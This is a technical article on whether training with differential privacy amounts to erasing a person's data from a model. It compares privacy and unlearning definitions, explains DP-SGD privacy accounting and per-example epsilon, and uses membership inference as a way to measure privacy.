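# Differential privacy and the erasure of a training example's influence

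## The claim, and what influence, privacy and erasure mean

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the output of an algorithm. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2006, and developers now use it when they train machine learning models on personal data. Machine unlearning, a field Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang named in 2015, studies how to remove a training example's influence from a trained model. Much of the work responds to the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and similar laws elsewhere. Both fields are relevant to whether a developer has to do anything to a model trained with differential privacy when someone withdraws their data.

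Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on patient records, and one patient later asks the hospital to erase hers. The hospital deletes the stored record but leaves the model unchanged, explaining that it trained with differential privacy, so no single record could have made much difference. Some researchers defend this reply. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a developer who trains with differential privacy, deletes the dataset, and ignores all later deletion requests, and it treats this as a legitimate way to honour deletion. Other researchers think this falls short of erasure. Understanding their objection requires a definition of a record's influence on a model.

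### Influence as a difference between distributions

Training a neural network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the starting weights are random and the software draws the examples in small random batches. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that parallel threads can also finish in an order that nobody controls. We can therefore treat a training algorithm A as a procedure that turns a dataset D into a probability distribution over models, written A(D). Each training run draws one model from that distribution.

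The patient's influence has to be a difference between two distributions of models, A(D) and A(D \ {x}), where x is her record and the backslash means "without". It cannot simply be the difference between the model the hospital has and the one it would get by retraining without her, because two runs on identical data would differ as well. Bourtoule and colleagues add that two runs on different data can end in the same parameters. Her record has no influence if the two distributions are identical, and a lot if some kinds of model are much more likely under one than under the other.

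Researchers often summarize that difference with the memorization score. Vitaly Feldman defined it in 2020 as the probability that a model predicts an example's label correctly when the example was in the training data, minus the same probability when it was not. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". Models trained on the photograph can learn to answer "chair", while models trained without it will answer "cat", so the score is high. An ordinary, correctly labelled cat photograph among thousands will score close to zero, because the model can learn the same thing from the others.

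Erasing the ordinary photograph may change the model very little. A model retrained without it would still recognise the cat, and so should a model that has correctly unlearned it. Unlearning has to remove only what training on that photograph added. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling this "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, such as everything the model has learned about cats. Differential privacy does not by itself remove a concept, since a private model can generalise very well and would need substantial modification to lose what it has learned. The patient, however, is asking about her own record, and most papers also call removing a single record's influence "unlearning".

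### Three definitions side by side

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ by the presence of one record. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set W of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ W] + δ

The set W can stand for any property one might check in a model, such as "it classifies this scan as malignant". ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance, roughly the chance that the ratio bound fails. The guarantee is called pure differential privacy when δ = 0 and approximate differential privacy when δ is above 0. D and D′ can swap places, so the limit applies in both directions. For example, when ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, if 2% of the models trained without the patient have some property, then between about 1.2% and 3.3% of the models trained with her have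 it.

Unlearning needs some further vocabulary. The examples to be deleted form the forget set S, and those that stay form the retain set, D \ S. A deletion procedure U takes the trained model, the forget set and, if it needs them, the data, and returns a new model. The usual standard of comparison is retraining from scratch, which means running A again on the retain set alone. Cao and Yang's original criterion, as *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) restates it, is that the result should have the same distribution as a retrained model:

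U(A(D), S, D) has the same distribution as A(D \ S)

This is exact unlearning. Retraining without the example achieves it by construction, but takes as much computation as training again. Very simple models allow a faster method. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an average. The average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 is 6. To delete the 10, we subtract its share and rescale, which gives (5/4) × (6 − 10/5) = 5. This is the average of the remaining four numbers, so the 10 no longer influences the result. Neural networks have no such formula, because each update in training depends on all the updates before it.

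The third definition relaxes the second by borrowing the tolerance of differential privacy. A deletion procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set W,

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ W] + δ

Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ W] + δ

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) state it in this form for a single record in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, and call it certified removal. The widely used version by Sekhari and colleagues differs only in that they also pass the retrained model through U, with an empty forget set, before comparing. A developer can then train without noise and leave all the randomness to U.

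| Guarantee | What it compares | With what | Permitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, δ)-differential privacy | Models trained on D | Models trained on any neighbour of D | ε and δ |
| Exact unlearning | Models trained on D, after deletion of S | Models retrained on D \ S | None |
| (ε, δ)-unlearning | Models trained on D, after deletion of S | Models retrained on D \ S | ε and δ |

Differential privacy is a property of training that covers every record at once and holds before anyone requests a deletion. Its definition does not involve deletion, whereas both unlearning definitions start from a particular request. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) stress in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* that unlearning therefore compares only models that share the same retain set, so it has to hide what the developer removed but can leave the remaining records exposed.

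### Why doing nothing is enough for one record

The hospital's reply rests on an argument of two lines.

1. Let U hand back the model untouched, so that U(A(D), {x}, D) = A(D).
2. D and D \ {x} are neighbours, so differential privacy already keeps the probabilities under A(D) and A(D \ {x}) within e^ε and δ of each other, in both directions, and that is the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning for x.

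Guo and colleagues make this argument in their paper on certified removal, remarking that data the algorithm never memorized does not need to be removed. Nobody in the field seems to dispute it. Heinzler and colleagues call the approach "passive" unlearning. People do complain about the loss of performance, which *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes as often excessive. Guo and colleagues see differential privacy and retraining as two ends of a range. Retraining requires computation when a removal request arrives, while differential privacy reduces accuracy from the first day, even if no request ever comes.

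The argument also has conditions, and the hospital could easily miss one. Triantafillou and colleagues specify that neighbouring datasets must differ by adding or removing a record. Some versions of differential privacy instead compare datasets in which one record replaces another. Under those versions, D and D \ {x} are not neighbours, so line 2 does not follow as written. The argument also covers only one record. If the patient contributed twelve scans and the training algorithm treated each as a separate record, her forget set has twelve members and the guarantee for it is weaker. Finally, the argument applies only to the model. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, point out that private training does not protect a dataset stored on a server that someone breaks into, which is why the arrangement of Cohen and colleagues has the developer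 delete the data after training.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on the size of ε. Huang and Canonne observe that deployed systems commonly run with ε well above 1. At ε = 8 the factor e^ε is about 3,000, so the bound allows a property found in 0.03% of models trained without the patient's record to appear in 89% of models trained with it. The actual difference may be far smaller. The two-line argument is as valid at ε = 8 as at ε = 0.5, but it guarantees less, so the hospital's reply means little unless it states ε.

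Membership inference, the attempt to guess from a model whether a given example was in its training data, is one way to give that number a practical meaning. Let W be the set of models for which an attacker's test returns "yes". The bound then limits the chance of a correct "yes" to e^ε times the chance of a false alarm, plus δ. With ε = 0.5, as in the earlier example, a test that raises a false alarm 2% of the time will catch a true member at most about 3.3% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. Researchers also use membership inference to test unlearning empirically. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof because it tries only one choice of W, while the proof covers all of them.

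### The objection that small is not zero

Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) considered differential privacy as a route to unlearning and rejected it. Private training keeps each example's contribution small, but "there remains a non-zero contribution from each point", and forgetting requires a contribution of zero. The privacy bound guarantees zero only when ε = 0, and an algorithm with ε = 0 cannot learn from its data. They list differential privacy among several "strawman" solutions. They also list certified removal there, partly because its guarantee is also probabilistic, even though it changes the model in response to the request. Their own method splits the data in advance so that only part of the system needs retraining.

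Suppose the developer had published the average of the five numbers with enough random noise added to make it differentially private, and the published figure was 7.3. When the owner of the 10 asks for deletion, the developer leaves the 7.3 unchanged. Nobody who looks at that figure can tell with any confidence whether the 10 was in the data. But the figure was drawn from a distribution centred on 6, and without the 10 the centre would have been 5. Someone who defends the hospital's reply would argue that an influence no observer can reliably detect is not worth removing. Bourtoule and colleagues would count the shift from 5 to 6 as a contribution that the developer should have removed.

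The two camps agree on the mathematics and on more of the definition than the tone of their dispute suggests. Bourtoule and colleagues also define unlearning by comparing distributions of models, and (ε, δ)-unlearning with both numbers set to zero is exact unlearning. The camps disagree over whether "erased" means that the model is identical to one that never had the record, or only hard to tell apart from it. If hard to tell apart is enough, the hospital is right about a single record, provided that it trained with a small ε and a small δ. With ε at 8, the bound alone would not show that the record was erased. If the models must be identical, the hospital is wrong at any usable ε.

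Retraining routinely achieves zero influence, which a private algorithm cannot, because the two definitions compare different things. Exact unlearning does not limit how heavily the new model depends on the retain set. Guo and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and labels each new case by the closest one. Deleting a stored example immediately removes all its influence, yet the classifier is not differentially private, since its answers depend directly on individual stored records. Exact erasure therefore does not guarantee privacy, nor does privacy guarantee exact erasure. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* distinguishes perfect retraining, which constrains what the outputs "are", from a privacy definition, which must constrain what they "reveal".

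It is not obvious which of the two readings the law supports. The GDPR gives people a right to "the erasure of personal data", and Cohen and colleagues note that it is hard to say what this covers once a model has been trained on the data. Sekhari and colleagues see the same ambiguity. They cite a 2021 order in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete models and algorithms derived from the data of users who had closed their accounts, as a sign that deleting the stored data may not be enough.

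Researchers have proposed further definitions, which also differ on the hospital's case. Cohen and colleagues propose "deletion-as-control", which requires that after a deletion, the developer's internal state and future behaviour not depend on the person's data, except through effects the data has already had on other people. Their formal version allows a gap of ε and δ, and a privately trained model satisfies it without ever changing. They note that under definitions that take retraining as the ideal, any useful model has to change after enough deletions. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) sort the existing definitions by whether perfect retraining satisfies them. They call the rule "train privately, then ignore all requests" a folklore definition of deletion, and place it among the definitions that perfect retraining does not satisfy.

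## Why differential privacy bounds expected results rather than a single model

People who doubt the hospital's reply sometimes object that differential privacy limits how much a record contributes to a model, but only in expectation. This wording has no single obvious source, though its parts are easy to find. *Differential Privacy*, a paper by Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues on how to choose ε, describes the guarantee as a bound on what one person's data can contribute to a public output, then derives a bound on expected costs. Bourtoule and colleagues applied the language of contribution to trained models, and on a poster about their work they list "Guarantee is probabilistic" as a drawback of private training. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn*, a blog post on the same project by Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot (2020), contrasts a strict definition of unlearning with a probabilistic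 one that removes "most (but not all)" of a person's contributions. Triantafillou and colleagues write that the memorization score measures a change in predictions "in expectation".

The sentence is a fair criticism for some meanings of "average" but not others. A release much simpler than a neural network is enough to show the difference between them.

### One record and one draw of noise

Suppose the hospital gives every patient a severity score between 0 and 1 and wants to publish the total. Our patient's score is 1. With her record the total is 41, and without it 40. Before publishing, the hospital adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away by the same factor for every unit of distance on either side. One patient can change the total by at most 1, so noise v with the density

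(ε/2) · e^(−ε|v|)

makes the release ε-differentially private, with δ = 0. The scale of this noise is 1/ε. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and a typical draw is a few units in size.

If the noise draw is fixed at 2.3, the hospital publishes 43.3 with the patient's record and 42.3 without it. The difference is exactly 1 for any fixed draw, and a smaller ε does not change it. At ε = 0.05 the noise has a scale of 20, and the record still moves the figure by 1. So ε does not bound the effect of a single record when the noise is fixed, although Bourtoule and colleagues describe it as a bound on the changes in model parameters that a single training point may induce.

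An outsider who sees 43.3 does not know how much of it is noise. Any figure above 41 is one unit closer to 41 than to 40, so it is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely with the patient's record as without it. The reverse holds for any figure below 40, and between 40 and 41 the ratio changes gradually from one value to the other. Setting ε = 0.5 therefore guarantees that no output is more than 1.65 times as likely under one dataset as under the other. This guarantee depends on the noise staying secret, since anyone who learns that it was 2.3 can subtract it and recover the 41.

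As with the noisy average of five numbers, the noise doesn't shift the centre of the distribution, which is 41 with the record and 40 without it. So if "in expectation" refers to the expected output, the slogan is wrong, and the error favours the hospital.

Both views matter when somebody acts on the published total. Suppose the hospital opens an extra ward whenever the total exceeds 43. This happens in 18.4% of runs with the patient's record and 11.2% without it, a ratio of 1.65. In 7.2% of runs, the noise falls between 2 and 3, and the ward opens only because her record is included. Dwork (2011) summarises differential privacy as a promise to the data subject that "you will not be affected, adversely or otherwise" by allowing the use of your data. That is not literally true for a patient in one of those runs. The promise concerns her chances before the noise is drawn, and even those can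 change by a factor of up to e^ε.

The two distributions do not determine the share of runs in which her record changed the result, because that share depends on how we pair the runs that include her record with the runs that do not. If we pair runs that use the same noise, the record changes the published figure in 100% of pairs. If we instead pair them so that the two figures coincide as often as possible, the figures are identical in about 78% of pairs. Both pairings leave the two distributions unchanged. Differential privacy constrains the distributions, so it does not determine this share either.

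### The definition, rewritten with averages

There is an exact sense in which differential privacy is a statement about expectations. Let f be any function that gives each possible model a number between 0 and 1, such as its error rate on a test set or the probability it assigns to "malignant" for a certain scan. Write E for the average over the randomness of training. Then A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if, for every such f and every pair of neighbouring datasets,

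E[f(A(D))] ≤ e^ε · E[f(A(D′))] + δ

The inequality implies the original definition. For any set W of models, let f equal 1 for the models in W and 0 for all others. The average of f is then the probability that the trained model is in W, so the inequality bounds that probability as the original definition requires.

For the other direction, choose a threshold t at random between 0 and 1. A model with f = 0.7 exceeds the threshold 70% of the time, so f is the share of thresholds that the model exceeds. Averaging over models gives

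E[f(A(D))] = ∫₀¹ Pr[f(A(D)) > t] dt

For each t, the original definition applies to the set of models with f above t, so the probability inside the integral is at most e^ε · Pr[f(A(D′)) > t] + δ. Integrating this bound over t from 0 to 1 gives e^ε · E[f(A(D′))] + δ, which completes the proof.

Bounding every such average is equivalent to bounding every probability, so the word "only" in the slogan is misplaced. The condition is also demanding, because f can be any question that someone might later ask the model.

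The inequality also applies to 1 − f, which often tightens the bound. Suppose that models trained without the patient assign an average probability of 40% to "malignant" for some scan. With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, models trained with her record must average between about 24% and 64%. If the average without her is 0.1%, the average with her can be at most 0.165%. The probability of a likely event can therefore change considerably in absolute terms. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a limit on ratios protects best against events that would otherwise be very unlikely, and they argue that most of the harms people fear from a leak are of this kind.

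A person deciding whether to join a study can assign a dollar cost to each bad outcome that might follow from the published result. Under pure differential privacy, her expected cost of joining is within a factor of e^ε of her expected cost of declining, provided only that no cost is negative. When δ is above 0, the costs must also have an upper limit, because the bound gains an extra term equal to δ times the largest possible cost. If declining carries an expected cost of $100 and the worst outcome would cost $1 million, then at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 the expected cost of joining is at most about $165 plus $10.

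Differential privacy compares the results when a person joins a study with the results when they decline and the study goes ahead anyway. Hsu and colleagues imagine a study that finds people in a certain town are prone to cancer. This finding could harm every resident, including those who did not take part, and differential privacy does not limit that harm.

### How far a private model can memorize one example

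The memorization score is a difference between two averages, so the same inequalities cap it. Write p for the chance of a correct prediction with the example in the training data, and q for the chance without it. Differential privacy applies to the correct predictions and, with the datasets swapped, to the incorrect ones:

p ≤ e^ε · q + δ

1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p) + δ

*An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) gives the same pair as limits on the false alarms and missed detections of any test for a record's presence. A correct prediction is such a test, if a crude one: q is its false-alarm rate and 1 − p its rate of misses. Adding the two lines and solving for the score, p − q, gives

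p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

| ε | Largest possible score (δ = 0) | Correct without the example | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.03% | 99.97% |

The last two columns show the pair of probabilities that maximizes the score. The bound nearly rules out memorization at ε = 0.1, but it rules out almost nothing at ε = 8 because a score can never exceed 1.

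For unusual examples, the first inequality alone can set a much lower limit than the table. If models trained without the cat photograph labelled "chair" answer "chair" 0.1% of the time, then at ε = 1 models trained with it can answer "chair" at most 0.27% of the time. The score is therefore below 0.002, and the label has had almost no effect. The score can reach the ceiling of 0.46 only for examples that models would get right about a quarter of the time without training on them. At ε = 8, the first inequality no longer provides this extra protection.

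The derivation doesn't require the prediction to be about the example itself, so it also bounds what Triantafillou and colleagues, following earlier work, call cross-influence, which is how training on one example affects the model's predictions for another. Adding the patient's scan to the training data can change the chance of a correct diagnosis for any other patient by at most the amounts in the table. A low memorization score, however, does not imply differential privacy. It shows only that one particular f changes little, and a record can affect a model in ways other than making it predict that record's label correctly.

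### Why a single retrained model settles little

A sceptical patient might ask the hospital to retrain once without her record and compare the two models. If the models disagreed about a scan, that would be weak evidence that her record had influenced the original, because any two training runs can differ, and the noise in private training makes them differ more.

*Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) measures how often two models trained on the same dataset, each with fresh noise, give different answers for the same input. If a share p of the models answer "yes", two models picked at random differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The paper doubles this probability to get a disagreement score from 0, when all the models agree, to 1, when they are evenly split.

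Researchers trained 5,000 logistic regression models, a simple kind of classifier, on synthetic data at several levels of ε. Without differential privacy, there was a single best model and so no disagreement. With differential privacy, every model reached at least 72% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%, yet for some inputs half the models predicted yes and half predicted no. The region of such inputs grew as ε fell. The researchers found the same trend on five real datasets from finance, healthcare and image classification. Disagreement varied between individual inputs, and its average could also differ between demographic groups.

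The reason stronger privacy changes more predictions has been worked out exactly for one method, which trains a logistic regression in the ordinary way and then adds normally distributed noise to the parameters. An input that the original model classified with little confidence lies near the boundary between the two classes, so a modest amount of noise is enough to change its classification. Stronger privacy needs more noise, which can also change the classification of inputs farther from the boundary.

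Suppose half of the models produced by the hospital's training procedure classify a certain scan as malignant. A single model retrained without the patient's record will then disagree with the hospital's current model on that scan half the time, whether removing her record leaves the share at 50% or raises it to 70%. Detecting the difference would require comparing the shares over many runs with her record and many without it.

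As ε falls, the distribution of models trained with the patient's record gets closer to the distribution trained without it, but any two models drawn from these distributions tend to disagree more. Someone who judges erasure by comparing two particular models would wrongly conclude that stronger privacy makes a record more influential.

Kulynych and colleagues worry mainly about fairness. A person whose loan application is rejected because of a random seed has a reasonable complaint, even if the model is accurate overall. The results also matter for erasure, because they show that the probabilities in the guarantee describe real variation in what a model does.

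### An average over training runs, not over people

The expectation in differential privacy is taken only over the randomness that the training algorithm generates, not over patients. The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including the pair that differs by the hospital's most unusual patient and pairs of datasets that the hospital will never hold. A guarantee that held only on average over patients would be far weaker, because it could protect most people well and still leave a few exposed.

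A hospital could protect 999 of its 1,000 patients perfectly and always publish the record of the last. The average exposure per patient would be tiny, but the outputs with and without the last patient's record would never overlap. The procedure would therefore satisfy differential privacy only at δ = 1, where every procedure does.

Measurements on a single model cannot reproduce this worst-case guarantee. In *Epsilon*, Negoescu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) propose a privacy score that an auditor can compute for one trained model without retraining. Because the model is fixed, the score takes its probabilities from the data by comparing the model's losses on its training records with its losses on fresh records from the same population. Its error rates are averages over people, so in a training set of 10,000, one badly exposed patient changes the rate of missed members by 0.01 of a percentage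 point.

Negoescu and colleagues distinguish this score from the ε of the training procedure. They link the two by proving that a lower bound on the procedure's privacy loss is at most the logarithm of the expected value of e raised to a model's score, taken over all the models the procedure might produce. A low score for one model therefore doesn't show how other runs would have turned out.

Strictly speaking, ε describes the training procedure, not the trained model. The same parameters could have come from a private procedure or an ordinary one, and Negoescu and colleagues note that an auditor who does not know how the developer trained a model cannot easily tell which. The procedure includes everything the developer did with the data. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a developer who runs private training and then keeps or discards the model according to its accuracy breaks the original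 (ε, δ) guarantee, even though each run was private on its own. The hospital's reply to the patient is a claim about how it trained the model, and she cannot check that claim by inspecting the model.

### How much one published output can reveal

The guarantee as described so far concerns probabilities before anyone sees a result, but the patient may care more about what people can infer from the one model the hospital released. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022), a guide to interpreting the guarantees with the 2020 US census in mind, distinguishes two interpretations. The guarantee limits the error rates of a test over many hypothetical runs in the frequentist interpretation, and how far an observer's beliefs can move in the Bayesian one.

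Pure differential privacy limits the evidence in every single output, so saying that it works "only in expectation" understates it. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees an output should multiply the odds that the record was present by the ratio of that output's probabilities with and without the record. This ratio lies between e^−ε and e^ε for every output. In the hospital's noisy total, a published figure of 95 would be very unlikely, but it would be only 1.65 times as likely with the patient's record as without it, the same ratio as for a figure of 42. An observer who started at even odds could become at most 62% confident that the record was present. A graph on the blog *Ted is writing things* shows the same limit for ε of about 1.1, with the logarithm of the ratio for Laplace noise rising to ε and then staying flat.

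Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Membership Inference*, turn this into a limit on attackers. In their setting, each record enters the training data independently with some known probability π. Whatever model comes out, the probability that the record was in the data is then at most

1 / (1 + e^−ε · (1 − π)/π)

and at least the same expression with e^ε in place of e^−ε. At ε = 2 and even odds, an attacker who answers "yes" is right at most 88% of the time. The best previous bound for large ε allowed about 93%. If only 1% of candidate records enter the training data, the limit at ε = 2 is 6.9%.

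Most of the protection in that second figure comes from the attacker's initial ignorance of who was in the data, and the model may still have made membership about seven times more likely than before. Thudi and colleagues suggest that if the probability that a record was absent stays above an agreed level, a developer could claim unlearning without deleting anything, because it can plausibly deny having used the record. This would be an odd answer to give our patient, since both she and the hospital know that her record was used.

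Approximate differential privacy does not limit every output, as Thudi and colleagues show with a logistic regression that has a single weight, starting at one million. One record is always in the training data, and the starting weight fits it so well that it produces almost no update. A second record is present with probability one half. Its label contradicts the model's prediction, so it pulls the weight down by 1, the most that the training rule allows. The developer takes one training step and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 4.0412, enough for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The attacker answers "present" whenever the final weight is below some threshold. As the attacker lowers the threshold, the share of "present" answers that are correct rises towards 100%, whereas pure differential privacy with the same ε would limit it to 73%.

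The result is correct, but it concerns extremely rare outputs. With a threshold midway between the two possible averages, the attacker is right about 55% of the time when guessing "present". That accuracy passes 73% only when the weight lands about 16 units below its starting value, which happens in roughly one run in 10,000 when the second record is present. It reaches 90% only when the weight lands about 36 units below, which happens about twice in 10^18 runs. Thudi and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on how probable the attacker's chosen outputs are and becomes useless only as that probability falls towards δ. The attacker's accuracy averaged over all outputs stays bounded even then. The phrase "only in expectation" fits best here, because approximate differential privacy limits averages and leaves the rarest outputs unprotected.

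The definition permits failures far worse than a thin tail of normal noise. *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* (Canonne, 2021) describes an algorithm that publishes a random fraction δ of the records in full and satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.001, it exposes ten people in every run. Unlike the hospital that always published the same person, it meets the definition because the ten are chosen at random and each patient's risk is only one in a thousand. Researchers therefore advise choosing δ far below one divided by the number of records.

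A small δ barely changes the memorization bound. At ε = 1, raising δ from 0 to 0.00001 increases the largest possible score by about five millionths. But if δ is the chance that a training run publishes the patient's record, any run where that happens reveals her record in full, even though the score averaged over runs barely changes.

The shape of the noise determines whether the rare outputs are a real danger, and ε and δ alone do not describe that shape. Canonne looks at the privacy loss Z, the logarithm of the probability ratio for the output that the algorithm produced. Pure differential privacy means that Z never exceeds ε. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if Z exceeds ε with probability at most δ, but the converse is false. In the example of Thudi and colleagues, Z exceeds 1 in about 4.5 runs in 100,000, which is several times more often than δ. The guarantee still holds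 because Z exceeds 1 by so little.

Rényi differential privacy is a variant that controls the size of the excess. For a chosen order α above 1, it requires

E[e^((α−1)Z)] ≤ e^((α−1)τ)

where the average is over the outputs of A(D) and τ plays a role similar to ε. This too is a bound on an expectation, but the exponential gives enormous weight to outputs that reveal a lot. An algorithm that publishes a record outright with any positive probability makes Z infinite on those runs, so the average is infinite and the algorithm fails the test for every τ.

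The normal noise in the one-weight model satisfies the inequality at α = 17 with τ of about 0.52, so Z exceeds 1 in fewer than five runs in 10,000 and exceeds 2 in fewer than one run in ten billion. DP-SGD, the usual private training method for neural networks, also adds normal noise, and Canonne writes that outright failures, such as publishing a record, do not really happen with the algorithms people use. If a hospital states its noise level or its Rényi parameters as well as ε and δ, the patient can rule out such failures.

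## How private training of neural networks limits each example, and what attacks measure

The hospital could add noise to a total because it knew that one patient changes the total by at most 1. Nobody can calculate such a limit for a neural network's finished weights, so DP-SGD limits and hides each example's effect at every training step. It modifies stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes how the model's error on each one would change with the weights (the example's gradient), and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

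### One step of DP-SGD

*A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (McMahan, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) describes the private version of this step. Suppose the hospital trains on 10,000 scans and, for simplicity, its model has only two weights.

1. Draw a batch. Each scan enters with probability q, independently of the others. With q = 0.01, a batch holds about 100 scans.
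2. Compute a separate gradient for each scan in the batch. Our patient's scan is unusual and the model gets it badly wrong, so its gradient is large: (6, 8), which has length 10.
3. Shrink every gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C, without changing its direction. With C = 1, the patient's gradient becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, −0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum. The number σ is called the noise multiplier. Here σ = 4.
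5. Divide by the expected batch size, 100, multiply by a learning rate η, say 0.5, and subtract the result from the weights.

With θ for the weights and n for the number of scans, the whole step is

θ_new = θ − (η/qn) · (Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise)

The patient's scan moves the weights by a distance of 0.005, while the noise typically moves each weight by about 0.02. Without clipping, her scan would have moved them by 0.05, and a more unusual scan could have moved them further, so no fixed amount of noise would have been enough. The model can still learn because the noise does not grow with the batch size. If the hundred clipped gradients mostly point in the same direction, their sum might have a length of 50, and noise of 4 per weight barely changes it.

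Clipping shortens her gradient and noise makes it hard to detect, but the gradient still enters the weights. Her scan appears in about ten batches over 1,000 steps. Each time, it moves the weights up to 0.005 away from where the same noise would have left them without her scan, and the program computes all later gradients from the shifted weights. Bourtoule and colleagues wanted to remove this contribution.

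The guarantee protects whatever unit the developer clips. McMahan and colleagues list several choices, including a single example's gradient and the whole model update from one user. A hospital that clips each scan's gradient separately protects individual scans, so to protect patients it would have to clip each patient's combined update.

### How the privacy cost adds up

With σ = 4, a step that is certain to use the patient's scan satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. But each step uses her scan only 1% of the time, and an observer does not know which steps those are. This lowers the cost of a step to

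ln(1 + 0.01 · (e − 1)) ≈ 0.017

and δ falls by the same factor of 100. The simplest way to account for 1,000 steps is to add up their costs, which gives ε = 17, a guarantee with almost no content.

Rényi differential privacy gives a much better total. At a fixed order α, the Rényi costs τ of the separate steps also add up, and the developer converts the total back only at the end:

ε = τ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

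At α = 61, each step adds about 0.0002 to the privacy loss, so 1,000 steps add about 0.20. Converting to ε with δ = 0.00001 adds another 0.19, for a final ε of about 0.4. The training is the same in both calculations, but the second accounts for the noise being independent from step to step. Steps that happen to reveal less than usual therefore tend to offset steps that reveal more.

Real training usually has less noise than this. McMahan and colleagues write that a noise multiplier near 1 typically gives a reasonable guarantee. They also recommend keeping a ledger of every batch drawn and every addition of noise, so that someone can recalculate ε if a tighter proof appears. The hospital could also show this ledger to a patient who cannot check its claim by inspecting the model.

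Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) note in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* that many implementations shuffle the data and work through it in order, although the standard analysis assumes that the program draws each batch at random. A developer who shuffles the data but reports the ε for random draws makes a weaker privacy claim, because that ε is only an approximation.

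### Why most examples cost less than the stated ε

The calculation above assumed that the patient's scan had a gradient of length 1 in every batch. Standard accounting assumes this maximum for every scan because differential privacy has to hold for every possible record. Once the model classifies a typical scan well, the scan's gradient may have a length of only 0.1. The noise is then forty times as large as the gradient instead of four times, and the scan's Rényi divergence per step falls to about a hundredth of the maximum.

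Yu and colleagues used this to compute a separate ε for each example. Their method records the length of each example's gradient during one training run and adds up the Rényi privacy losses those lengths imply. Measuring every gradient at every step would be too slow, so they measured them three times per pass through the data and rounded the lengths. On 1,000 examples, the estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with the exact values.

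On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, the stated ε was 7.8. The method gave individual values from 1.0 to 7.8, with a median of 6.7, and about 35% of the photographs reached the maximum. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the stated ε was 2.4, the median individual value was 0.43, and only about 3% of examples reached the maximum.

The examples that the model fitted worst had the highest ε values. On all the datasets, an example's ε had a correlation above 0.9 with the logarithm of its final training error. On CIFAR-10, the average ε was 44% higher for cats, the class the model recognised least accurately, than for automobiles, the class it recognised most accurately. When a model predicted gender from photographs of faces, the average ε was 35% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest.

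These differences correspond to real differences in exposure to attack. Yu and colleagues ran a simple membership inference attack on models trained without privacy, and it was right 79.7% of the time for cats and 61.4% for ships, the class with the lowest average ε. Against the privately trained models, the same attack did little better than random guessing for every class.

### What an individual bound can promise someone who asks for deletion

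An individual ε of 1.0 does not necessarily give a patient a stronger guarantee of erasure than the 7.8 the hospital states for everyone. Yu and colleagues calculate the individual value along one observed sequence of models, whereas erasure concerns the whole distribution of models. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) object in *Gradients Look Alike* that individual values are valid guarantees only if the intermediate models are not random, and in DP-SGD they are random.

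Thudi and colleagues' own analysis removes that condition. It fixes one dataset and one added record, and bounds the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between training with the record and training without it. The standard proof takes the largest divergence at each step for any model that training could reach, and adds these up. Thudi and colleagues proved that one can instead use a kind of average of the divergence over the models that training tends to reach, weighted towards those where it is larger. They repeated the training ten times to estimate this average.

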